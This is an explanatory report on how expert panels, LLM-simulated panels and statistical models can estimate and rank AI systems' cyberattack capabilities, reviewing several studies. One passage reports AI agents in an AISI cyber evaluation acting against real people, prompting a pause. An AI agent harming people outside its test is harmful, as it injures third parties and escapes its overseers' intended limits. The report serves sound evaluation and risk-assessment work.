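Language models can also answer seed questions, and their results reveal a weakness in one common type. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) ran Delphi panels made up entirely of language models. Each panel had five copies of one model playing different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. In the full procedure, a language model also mediates between rounds. A three-round Delphi with people usually takes three to four months. Repeating three human studies with language models cost about $180 in total.

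To test the panels' accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used published results from Cybench, CyberGym and BountyBench, which measures how well AI agents detect, exploit and fix real flaws. They removed one result at a time, showed the panels the rest and asked them to estimate the missing number. The panels made a single round of estimates.

Estimates by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores, depending on the model and the benchmark, and their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the remaining scores would have given an error of 12 to 20 points.

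Their ranges were much worse. The range of values that panellists considered plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as proper confidence intervals. But if an expert gave 90% ranges with the same hit rate on 20 seed questions, about 4 to 12 true values would fall outside them, when only 2 should. A panel like this could rank AI systems almost correctly and still badly understate the uncertainty in that ranking.

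The high correlations also make ranking look easier than it is. Every agent on BountyBench is much better at fixing flaws than at detecting them, so a panel can do well just by knowing the type of task. Guessing the average for each type gives a correlation of 0.79. When Lorenz and Fritz compared agents only within the same type of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71, down from at least 0.95 overall.

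Lorenz and Fritz also compared the panels with human experts. On malware questions from a 2025 study by Murray and colleagues, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by almost 17. On the ice-sheet questions, both models' medians for 2050 under high warming were about half the human median. Nobody knows the true answers to either set, so agreement with people is only indirect evidence of accuracy.

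### When a name gives the answer away

Lorenz and Fritz then hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels saw only numbers. The correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. On BountyBench, the correlation within task types fell from 0.71 to 0.30. Describing the benchmark without naming the agents barely helped, so most of the accuracy came from knowing which model's score was missing.

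The negative correlations are what one would expect from panels with little to go on except the other scores, so they don't mean that the panels had the ranking backwards. Suppose three models score 20%, 40% and 60%, and someone guesses each score by averaging the other two. The guesses are 50%, 40% and 30%, a perfect negative correlation with the actual scores, because leaving out a higher score leaves a lower average.

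The model names helped one panellist estimate GPT-4o's score. It judged that GPT-4o was weaker than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had scored 60%, but clearly stronger than o3-mini, which had scored 22.5%, and settled on about 30%. The estimate is sensible, but someone who follows AI news could make it without understanding exploits.

The panels probably weren't relying on memorised scores. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench results from memory, the errors were about three to four times as large. But the agent descriptions may have contained hints. The BountyBench agent with the highest exploitation score had a description that emphasised exploit development.

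A model's reputation is useful evidence, since generally capable models tend to be better at hacking. But expert judgment adds most where reputation is misleading, as it would have been for Claude Opus 4.7, which did worse on ExploitGym than its predecessor. Reputation also helps less with a model that has just taken the lead. On CyberGym, the panels made their largest errors when the missing agent was better than every agent they could see.

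An analyst can check for this problem by giving draft seed questions to a panel of language models twice, with and without the model names. In Lorenz and Fritz's accuracy tests, a panel of five cost a dollar or less per question. If the panel is accurate only when the names are included, the question mainly tests knowledge of reputations and shouldn't be used to set the experts' weights.

The analyst should choose the seed questions before seeing the results. If the analyst keeps only the questions with surprising answers, even a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges will miss the answer more than one time in ten.

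Trial panels can also expose unclear wording. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2025 ransomware study by Barrett and colleagues, which included a question about the size of ransom payments. According to the background information, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. Four of the five members of each language-model panel multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000, while the human experts had started from $550,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, all ten panellists started within 6% of $550,000.

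In the original version, discussion worsened the answer of the one Opus panellist who had read the question as intended, which cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing the others' answers. Discussion also removed most of the variety within a panel. On the ransomware questions, the gap between specialists played by the same model shrank from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, but the gap between models playing the same specialist stayed above 4. An analyst who wants a second opinion would therefore do better with a second model than with another persona.

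### The Zero Energy forecast

AISI in effect made a forecast about its own test, Zero Energy, and the forecast was wrong. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." This could suggest that specialists underestimate AI, since few people know more about these tests than the staff who build them.

A single miss is weak evidence of overconfidence, partly because "a lot longer" contains no date or probability. Suppose AISI had been 90% sure that the range would last into 2027. A calibrated forecaster would be wrong 10% of the time and an overconfident one might be wrong 40% of the time, so the miss would be fairly strong evidence of overconfidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4. If AISI had been only 60% sure, a calibrated forecaster would be wrong 40% of the time and an overconfident one perhaps 60%, for a ratio of 1.5.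 Without the original probability, nobody can tell which ratio applies.

Wrong predictions are also more newsworthy than correct ones, so De Zoete would have had less reason to post that a range had lasted about as long as expected. The configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, so part of the error may have been in judging the range rather than the models.

The date a range is first solved also depends on when somebody tests it. GPT-6 Astra, whose results OpenAI published in September, solved Zero Energy too, so a capable enough model may have existed before AISI finished building the range. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people. It was ready to resume most of its testing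 around the start of October, with tighter controls on internet access. A question about whether any model would solve a new AISI range by mid-September could have resolved as "no" because of the pause alone.

AISI could make its next forecast much more informative by asking each staff member for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles before the first test. Scoring those answers over several ranges would show whether staff really underestimate new models.

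### Nine example questions

The questions below cover several kinds of evidence. Experts would answer each with three quantiles, and the analyst would specify the model versions, tools, budget and safeguards.

| Question | How it resolves | How it could leak or go stale |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular has tested a new model on FrontierCyber's 226 challenges but not published the result. How many did it solve? | Irregular gives the analyst the total in advance | The developer announces the score, or experts guess it from the model's reputation |
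| Two models have similar general ability. By how many percentage points does the first lead on ExploitGym? | The analyst runs both in the same harness with the same limits | Either company publishes a score or replaces its model |
| What percentage of a model's successful ExploitGym attacks still work with standard defences on? | The analyst reruns the successful tasks | Published figures for older models become anchors |
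| How many days after AISI finishes its next range will a model first solve it? | AISI's test logs | AISI delays testing or changes the range |
| A model submits its 100 most confident reports of serious flaws in open-source software. How many are wrong? | Two reviewers apply a written definition | Public bug trackers reveal the verdicts, or the definition changes |
| How many dollars does a model typically spend before finding a serious flaw in a named program? | The analyst takes the median of several runs | Someone publishes a flaw in that program, or prices change |
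| Experts read the first half of 40 attack logs without model names. How many of the attacks went on to succeed? | The complete logs | The logs circulate, or their style identifies the model |
| Experts read 50 flaw reports from each of two unnamed models. How many more of the first model's reports are correct? | Reviewers who don't know the source check all 100 | The reports match published vulnerabilities |
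| How long did professionals typically take to complete a private puzzle? | Timing records from at least five people | Someone publishes a solution; otherwise the answer ages slowly |

The two questions based on unnamed logs and reports are the best at keeping experts from relying on a model's reputation, because the experts have to judge the work itself. These questions are also the closest to what a practitioner does when reading a model's output. To check whether experts can still identify the models, the analyst can ask them to guess which model produced each item. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the questions need rewriting or a different pair of models.

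The question about false alarms needs the most careful definition because a report can describe a real bug that isn't a vulnerability, as happened at curl. An expert's answer could be excellent under one definition and look badly wrong under another.

A subtler problem with the time question is that the analyst may not be able to score an answer while the range remains unsolved. If an expert gives quantiles of 30, 120 and 400 days and the range is still unsolved after 90 days, the true value could be in any of the expert's three higher intervals. Dropping unresolved questions would leave only the ranges that were solved quickly, making experts who always expect fast progress look better than they are. The analyst can instead ask for the probability that a model will solve the range within 90 days and use the Brier score, but would then need many more questions.

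Nine questions are too few for reliable weights, but most of them can be reused with other models, programs or puzzles to make more. The analyst should spread the questions across several companies' models, so that one surprise doesn't make many of the judges' answers wrong at once. Questions about defences, false alarms and human working times also reduce this risk, because their answers depend less directly on how strong the newest model is.

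Employees of AI companies may already know some of the unpublished results. If so, the analyst should drop those questions for the whole panel, because calibration scores based on different numbers of questions aren't comparable. The panel also needs a rule about AI assistants, because an expert who asks a chatbot for a model's likely benchmark score may get a very good estimate, and the expert's calibration score would then be a poor measure of their own judgment.

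## What happened when security experts turned benchmark scores into estimates?

A benchmark score doesn't show directly how much a model would help a real attacker. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have asked experts to estimate this. Their work is useful for anyone planning an expert panel on AI hacking ability, partly because of the problems they ran into.

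### Five puzzles and a criminal group

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot that SaferAI published in March 2025. The participants considered a criminal group that has used targeted emails to get into a large company's systems and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

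The researchers showed the participants five Cybench puzzles, one at a time. For each, the participants imagined that it was the hardest puzzle a model could solve, and estimated the group's chance of making the malware with that model's help. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest puzzle in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. The participants assumed that the group had full access to the model, so the estimates exclude the effect of safeguards.

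The researchers invited twenty experts, and seven completed the two-hour workshop. Two had misread the question, so the researchers excluded their estimates. The remaining estimates rose from the 25% baseline to 30–35% for models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to 40–65% for a model that saturated Cybench.

The upper range is wide mainly because the participants worked in two groups that came to different conclusions. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are too tidy to reveal much about real malware development, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. Five experts gave usable answers throughout, and their final estimates for the four easier puzzles average out like this:

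| Fastest human solution | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |

For the four-hour puzzle, everyone in Group A said 55% or 60% and both members of Group B said 33%, so the 48% figure doesn't represent anyone's opinion.

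Discussion seems to have widened the split between the two groups. Before they discussed the four-hour puzzle, Group A's estimates ran from 40% to 60%, and the groups' averages were 18 percentage points apart. Afterwards, Group A's estimates ran only from 55% to 60%, and the averages were 25 points apart. If all five participants had been in one group, they might have settled on a single figure and looked much more certain than they were. But discussion also seems to have corrected a mistake. One participant put the group's chance at 75% for the easiest puzzle, then cut this to 30% after hearing from the others.

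The participants had only fifteen minutes per puzzle, including discussion, and some of the wording was unclear. They asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or just once. Some also felt pushed to raise their estimates at each step because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Shuffling the puzzles would easily fix this.

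### Nine scenarios, one of them estimated by people

SaferAI's next study, from December 2025, was much more ambitious. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. They calculated the expected damage per year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

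The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of completing each step, given that the previous one worked. The researchers first estimated each factor without AI. They then asked how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task from Cybench or BountyBench.

Of the 43 security experts approached, nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol, with two rounds of estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Ten factors at five levels of AI capability required 50 estimates, or 200 numbers, per round.

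Because this asks a lot of busy specialists, the experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. A language model playing five different specialists estimated the other eight, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. The finding that the AI of 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios is therefore based mostly on a language model's estimates.

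The researchers combined the answers using Monte Carlo simulation. In each round, the computer picks one expert, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times gives a distribution for the total damage. Using one expert for all the values in a round is sensible because someone who expects many attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage. The computer picks every expert equally often, so their answers have equal weight.

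### Where people and language models disagreed

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks got harder, their disagreement about quantities grew, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because these quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

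Some answers look like slips. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. With equal weighting, these answers count as much as careful ones.

For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues compared the human experts with specialists simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated specialists' probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. Multiplying the factors compounds such differences. In some cases the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the model's, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

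The human experts became less certain as they considered more capable AI, which is reasonable because nobody had yet seen such systems used in attacks. The simulated experts' uncertainty showed no such pattern. They also sometimes predicted less help from a model that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told that it could solve all the easier ones too.

In the scenarios for state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated specialists reasoned that unreliable tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the drop occurred because their estimates left out rare, very expensive attacks. Suppose that without AI an attack has a 95% chance of costing $1 million and a 5% chance of costing $100 million, for an average of about $6 million. If a simulated specialist then gives a range of $1 million to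 $3 million with AI, the average falls to about $2 million, even though the typical attack costs more.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. That seems right, especially for the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated.

### GovAI's survey on computer worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) studies worms that destroy or encrypt data. It estimates that the two best-known cases, WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, respectively.

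The researchers ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and invited 33 people. Eight security experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments) took part in July and August 2025. A second wave in December and January had 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts. Participants read a 16-page briefing that left out the researchers' own estimates, and received about $700 on average.

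The main questions compared two versions of 2026. In one, AI had stopped improving. In the other, a study had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop "elite exploits" within three months of full-time work. An elite exploit needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker a high degree of control and works on more than 10 million systems. The participants assumed that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards. These are the median answers from the first wave, with the chances in the no-improvement columns worked back from the reported increases:

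| Question about 2026 | Experts, no AI improvement | Experts, elite exploits | Superforecasters, no AI improvement | Superforecasters, elite exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The damage figures for a world without better AI are hard to believe. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only worms since 2009 that meet the definition and caused at least $1 billion of damage, and their combined damage averages less than $1 billion a year over that period. Halstead and Righetti also find these figures implausible and put more weight on their other estimates.

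The question format may explain some of the excess. Participants gave a probability for each range of total damage, up to $1–10 trillion. The median answer for that top range was only about 0.1%, but 0.1% of $3 trillion is $3 billion, which alone is several times the historical average. Few people can tell whether they think a chance is 0.1% or 0.01%, yet the total depends heavily on the difference.

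The ratios between the two worlds are more consistent. The experts' estimated chance of a $10 billion worm was 3.5 times as high with elite exploits, and their expected damage was about 4.5 times as high. For the superforecasters, the ratios were 3 and 3.3. The same people gave both sets of answers, so the consistency isn't independent confirmation, but whatever inflated the damage figures seems to have inflated them in both worlds.

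The survey also asked when AI would reach this level. The median expert expected it in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster around 2029 or 2030. Mythos Preview came out about eight months after the survey. Halstead and Righetti now think both forecasts look too conservative and an open-weight model as capable as Mythos might already meet the condition. If so, the panel made much the same mistake as the specialists who expected AI to match virologists after 2030.

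### Nobody scored the experts

None of the three panels answered seed questions. The superforecasters had been tested, but on geopolitics. Most of the GovAI questions were also conditional on a hypothetical study, so nobody will be able to score those answers later.

In the December study, Murray and colleagues measured whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. They call this measure "coherence to consensus" and point out that it isn't calibration, because the whole group could be wrong. An expert who confidently disagreed with the group and was right would score badly.

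Without scores, an analyst has no good way to choose between the pilot's two groups. For a model that can solve the four-hour puzzle, Group A's average implies that AI adds 33 percentage points to the criminals' chance of success, and Group B's implies 8. An analyst who has to use these results should report both figures instead of the average, and would be wise to assume that the experts' ranges in all three studies are too narrow, since most experts in the classical model studies were badly calibrated.

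Seed questions could have helped, because the groups disagreed about how well puzzle-solving carries over to messier work, which is partly testable. An analyst could give experts a model's puzzle scores and ask how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones it completes on average. If Group A's answers to such questions were consistently too high, its malware estimates would deserve less weight. But at the pilot's pace, fifteen questions would take nearly four hours, twice as long as the whole workshop.

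Even good scores on cyber ranges wouldn't show that an expert can predict what criminals will do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that there is too little data on harm from AI to validate models like theirs. As one check, they suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage doesn't rise, something in the model needs revising.

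### Many narrow questions or one broad one?

SaferAI's method multiplies the answers to many narrow questions. The alternative is to show experts everything known about an AI model and ask directly how much damage it will do in a year. People who study AI risk disagree about which works better.

The argument for asking experts to estimate the overall outcome directly is that a fixed formula leaves out too much. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals will attack. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, and governments may step in. Attackers may also run out of easy targets. Any of these could change the answer more than a careful estimate of one step in an attack, and experts can at least try to allow for them. Murray and colleagues accept that their models don't include defenders' reactions in any detail.

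Asking experts directly also lets them use more than a benchmark score. Someone who has read transcripts of a model's attacks on a cyber range knows much about its abilities that a solved Cybench task doesn't show.

When a question is broad, each expert can imagine a different scenario. Two of seven people misread even the pilot's narrow question about one step of one attack. Narrow questions also help defenders see where the risk comes from and which step to block, and critics can object to a particular number instead of a total.

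Supporters of narrow questions also find that experts agree on them more easily. This is a weaker argument than it sounds, because experts who agree about every step but not about the total must disagree about how the steps combine or about something the steps leave out. Using the organisers' formula hides that disagreement. Supporters can reply that experts who disagree about the total may only have been picturing different attacks.

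The GovAI survey shows that people can also disagree widely about one part of an estimate and still reach similar totals. The survey asked how likely it was that at least one team of ten experienced hackers would launch a destructive worm within a year if it could. The median expert said 60%, the median superforecaster said 90%, and Halstead and Righetti themselves said 4%. Yet the three sets of answers usually led to expected damages within a factor of ten of one another, so the totals alone would not have shown this disagreement.

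Breaking up a question can also compound errors. If ten factors are each 20% too high, their product is about six times the true value. If each is equally likely to be 20% too high or too low, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.8. Breaking up a question is much safer when the errors are unrelated, but experts who overestimate AI at one step will probably do so at the next. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that breaking up a question sometimes improves accuracy, but also that simple models usually forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are scarce. Their own worm model has only three factors for each type of attacker.

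Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment. They would randomly split a large panel of experts in two and choose at least fifteen outcomes that will soon be known. Half the experts would answer narrow questions, and the researchers would combine their answers with a formula published in advance. The other half would give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each outcome directly. The researchers would then score both sets of combined answers for calibration and information. GovAI asked one panel both kinds of question, but it had no true answers to compare the responses against, and it supplied the damage figures for the narrow version itself.

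The outcomes should include both cyber range results, such as how far a new model gets, and real-world results, such as the number of ransomware victims that a national agency records next quarter. In the real world, criminals can change their plans and companies can buy better defences, but neither happens on a range. If direct questions did better only on the real-world outcomes, it would probably be because the formula misses those reactions. If narrow questions did better on both, the vagueness of broad questions would be a bigger problem than the missed reactions.

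Until someone runs this experiment, broad, direct questions look better for ranking AI systems. Their main disadvantage is that the outcome can be hard to define, but here it is usually a test result, which is easy to define. Experts can still explain their reasoning step by step.

### What a ranking can take from these studies

These studies estimate risk at a given capability level and don't compare named models. To apply the SaferAI results to a model, an analyst finds the hardest benchmark task the model can solve and looks up the matching estimate. The benchmark alone therefore determines the ranking, and two models that both solve the benchmark's hardest task will tie.

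The conversion can even make the ranking of models less accurate, because a model can solve hard tasks while failing easier ones. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI's researchers had language models help rank its tasks from 1 (easiest) to 47. They add up the ranks of the tasks a model has solved, then find how many of the easiest tasks would give about the same total. If a model solves only the tasks ranked 20 and 26, its total is 46. The nine easiest tasks add up to 45, so the method treats task 9 as the hardest the model can solve. A model with a rare but serious skill would therefore look much weaker than it is.

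Expert estimates are more useful for judging how much a gap between two models matters. In the pilot, the two-hour puzzle took the fastest human team almost three times as long as the 42-minute one, but the experts thought that solving it would help criminals no more than solving the shorter one. One expert described it as more tedious than creative. The four-hour puzzle raised the average estimate by 13 percentage points. A ranking that treated every increase in solving time as equally important would miss this difference.

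The studies also suggest which skills a ranking should emphasise. Halstead and Righetti argue that developing elite exploits, which includes finding the flaws, is much harder than all the other work of making a destructive worm. A ranking for the risk of such worms should give most weight to tests of finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software, and less to tests of long attacks on a single company's network. No single factor dominated in SaferAI's nine scenarios, so a ranking for cybercrime in general would need a broader mix of tests.

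The consistent ratios in the worm survey are a reason to ask experts for comparisons. A panel could see the results of two unnamed models side by side and estimate the ratio of their success rates at a defined attack.

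## How can all the evidence be merged into one ranking?

An analyst who has test scores, range results and a panel of scored experts can combine them in three main ways. The simplest is to rank the systems separately on each source and add up the ranks. Another is to average the experts' probabilities. The most thorough is to use a Bayesian model, which treats each system's ability as unknown and estimates the abilities that best fit all the evidence. This takes more work, but it can account for how far one system leads another, how many runs that lead is based on, and how much the sources overlap.

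### Adding up ranks

The Borda count, which dates from the 18th century, adds up a system's ranks across all the lists:

total for A = A's rank on source 1 + A's rank on source 2 + ...

The system with the lowest total comes first. *What are the best systems?* (2022) uses this method to rank language systems across many tasks. The method quickly approximates the ranking that differs least from all the lists taken together.

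A Borda count doesn't need the sources to share a scale, so an analyst can combine percentages, dollars and steps completed. But it ignores the size of each lead. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none, while GPT-5.5 led 22 to 12 on ExploitGym's Linux kernel tasks. Only the second lead could easily be luck, yet the models tie in a Borda count of these two results.

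The order of two systems can also depend on which other systems are in the lists. Suppose A beats B on benchmarks and on a cyber range, but an expert panel prefers B. A's ranks add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B's to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A is ahead. If C and D are then added, and they come last on the benchmarks and the range but the panel places them between B and A, A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5. B is now ahead, even though there is no new evidence about either system.

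This happens with real data too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models by accuracy, speed and answer length in each of the 57 subjects of a general-knowledge test. In 44 subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two others.

Comparing models in pairs by majority vote avoids that problem but can produce cycles. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 subjects. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule that works for every possible set of rank lists can always give a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to the others, and avoid copying one list.

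Several tests of hacking ability would probably conflict less than accuracy, speed and brevity do. Majority voting is safe if the lists are similar enough in structure, for example if the models can be arranged in a line so that, on each criterion, one model ranks highest and the others rank lower the further they are from it. This held in all 57 subjects for 41% of the combinations of models and criteria that Gordienko and colleagues tried.

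The Borda count can work poorly when scores are missing. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a statistical model of rank lists on two incomplete collections of image-and-text results. The Borda rankings had correlations of 0.35 and 0.08 with a ranking by average score, while the statistical model's rankings had correlations of 0.79 and 0.64. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) adapts Borda-style ranking to missing scores, but the resulting ranking still doesn't show how large each lead was.

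### Pooling experts' probabilities

If experts state the probability that A is better than B, the analyst can combine their answers directly. A linear pool is the weighted average that Cooke's classical model uses:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + ...

The weights add up to 1. A logarithmic pool averages the log odds instead:

log odds of *P* = *w*₁ × log odds of *p*₁ + *w*₂ × log odds of *p*₂ + ...

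Linear and logarithmic pooling can give very different answers. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes an example in which one expert says 99.9% and another says 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives about 75% and the logarithmic pool about 97%. The paper argues that the higher figure makes sense if both experts are well calibrated, because the first must have very strong evidence and the second has none either way.

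Most experts who have answered seed questions were not well calibrated, though, and a logarithmic pool gives an overconfident expert a lot of influence. An expert who says 0% forces the pooled answer to 0%, whatever the others say. The linear pool is therefore safer for a panel whose calibration is unknown.

Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the right formula depends on where the experts got their information. Suppose three experts each say there is a 90% chance that A is better. If they all read the same report, the combined answer should stay at 90%. If each started at 50% and then saw separate evidence, each piece multiplied the odds by 9, so together they multiply the odds by 729 and the combined answer should be 99.9%. Both pools would give 90% in either case.

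A panel on AI hacking falls between these extremes, because its members have read many of the same evaluations but have also used the models themselves. The analyst therefore needs a way to represent partial overlap. Pools also have a more basic limitation. They combine probabilities, so someone has to convert the benchmark scores into a probability that A is better than B.

### Giving each system an ability

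A Bayesian model does the conversion by treating every result as a clue to the same unknown abilities. Each system gets an ability under stated conditions. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that says which abilities are plausible before seeing the results, and then applies Bayes' rule:

probability of a set of abilities ∝ prior × P(test scores) × P(range results) × P(experts' choices).

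Each P is the probability of seeing those results if the systems had those abilities, and ∝ means "is proportional to". (Multiplying them assumes that the sources' errors are independent, which the worked example below corrects.)

Test scores enter the ranking through the item response equation given earlier, in which the expected score is logistic(*a* × (*C* − *D*)). Real scores differ from this prediction, so the equation also needs an error term. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates model capabilities to track AI prices, puts the typical error at 0.449 in log odds. With an error of that size, an AI model expected to score 50% would often score between 39% and 61%.

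Perfect scores need care because their log odds are infinite. *The Price of Intelligence* counts 100% as 99.9%, which has log odds of 6.9. Counting it as 99% would give 4.6, so this arbitrary choice can change a model's position substantially. The analyst can avoid the problem by entering the number of tasks solved instead of the percentage.

Range results enter as success counts in the same way. If a system completes the range with probability *p* = logistic(*a* × (*C* − *D*)), the chance of *k* successes in *n* independent runs is proportional to

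*p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*).

On The Last Ones, the newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The gap in log odds is 1.25, with a standard error of 0.94. This result alone gives a probability of about 90% that Mythos Preview is better on that range. If each model had made 100 attempts, with 60 and 30 successes, the gap would be the same but the standard error would fall to 0.30.

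Experts enter through blind choices. An expert reads two attack logs or flaw reports without the models' names and picks the one that shows more skill. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns such choices into abilities:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(A − B).

If A is one unit more able than B, an expert should prefer A's work 73% of the time, rising to 88% if A is two units more able.

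Some experts choose more carefully than others. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater a reliability *q* between 0 and 1:

P(A preferred to B) = *q* × logistic(A − B) + (1 − *q*) × ½.

A rater with a *q* of 0.6 makes an informed choice 60% of the time and picks at random otherwise. With a one-unit gap in A's favor, this rater would prefer A's work 64% of the time.

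Aczel and colleagues estimate *q* from the votes themselves, so raters whose choices fit the overall ranking gain influence. This works well for spotting people who click at random, but it is riskier for security experts, who may share a mistake.

Seed questions give an independent check. The analyst shows each expert pairs in which the better piece of work is already known and obvious to a competent reader. Someone with reliability *q* should be right in a share (1 + *q*) / 2 of cases, so 16 correct answers out of 20 suggest a *q* of 0.6. But 16 out of 20 is also compatible with a *q* anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the model should treat each expert's reliability as uncertain too. (Cooke's scores are for quantiles and don't convert directly into *q*.)

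The analyst also has to check that a one-unit gap between models means the same in the expert judgments as in the benchmark scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows how to do this with language models as judges, which compared records of how different AI models had solved easy tasks. The researchers calibrated the judges on older models of known ability, then used the judges' choices to predict how newer models would do on harder tasks.

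For cybersecurity, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.39 for guessing the older models' average ability. Asking a judge to rate one record at a time did no better than guessing, with an error of 1.48, which supports asking for comparisons instead of ratings. Removing the models' commands and tool output from what the judges saw raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79, so a human panel should probably get complete logs too, not just summaries.

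In early 2025, the judges underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models by 2 to 3 units. These were a new kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering. An expert who learned to read older models' logs could make the same mistake when another new kind of model arrives.

A computer draws thousands of possible sets of abilities for the systems, drawing those that better fit all the evidence more often, and ranks the systems in each draw. If A is above B in 9,000 of 10,000 draws, the probability that A is better is 90%. The probability of the complete ranking A, B, C is the share of draws with that order. Adding a new system can slightly change A's lead over B, but only because its results provide more information about the tests.

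### A worked example

Suppose three sources all put A ahead of B. The numbers are invented, and all three leads are on the same ability scale:

| Source | A's lead | Standard error | Weight if errors are independent | Weight if experts had read the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 48% | 53% |
| Official range | 0.4 | 0.6 | 33% | 40% |
| Experts | 0.6 | 0.8 | 19% | 6% |

If the errors are independent, each source's weight is 1 divided by its squared standard error, which gives 4 for the benchmarks, 2.78 for the range and 1.56 for the experts. The weighted average lead is 0.63, with a standard error of 1 / √(4 + 2.78 + 1.56), or 0.35. The lead is therefore 1.82 standard errors above zero, and the probability that A is really ahead is 96.5%, assuming a flat prior.

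Now suppose the experts had read the benchmark scores before judging, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the benchmarks' errors. The average lead stays at 0.63, but its standard error rises to 0.38 and A's probability of being ahead falls to 94.9%. Clemen (1987) studied this kind of dependence, which arises when experts share information, in *Combining Overlapping Information*.

The experts' weight falls much more, from 19% to 6%, because most of what they say is already in the benchmark scores. At a correlation of 0.625, their weight would be zero, and above that it would be negative. A negative weight makes mathematical sense but depends on knowing the correlation precisely, so an analyst who sees one should usually leave the source out.

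Double counting is the extreme case, with a correlation of 1. If the analyst entered the same benchmark results twice and treated them as independent, perhaps because a news story repeated them, A's probability would rise from 96.5% to 99.2% without any new information.

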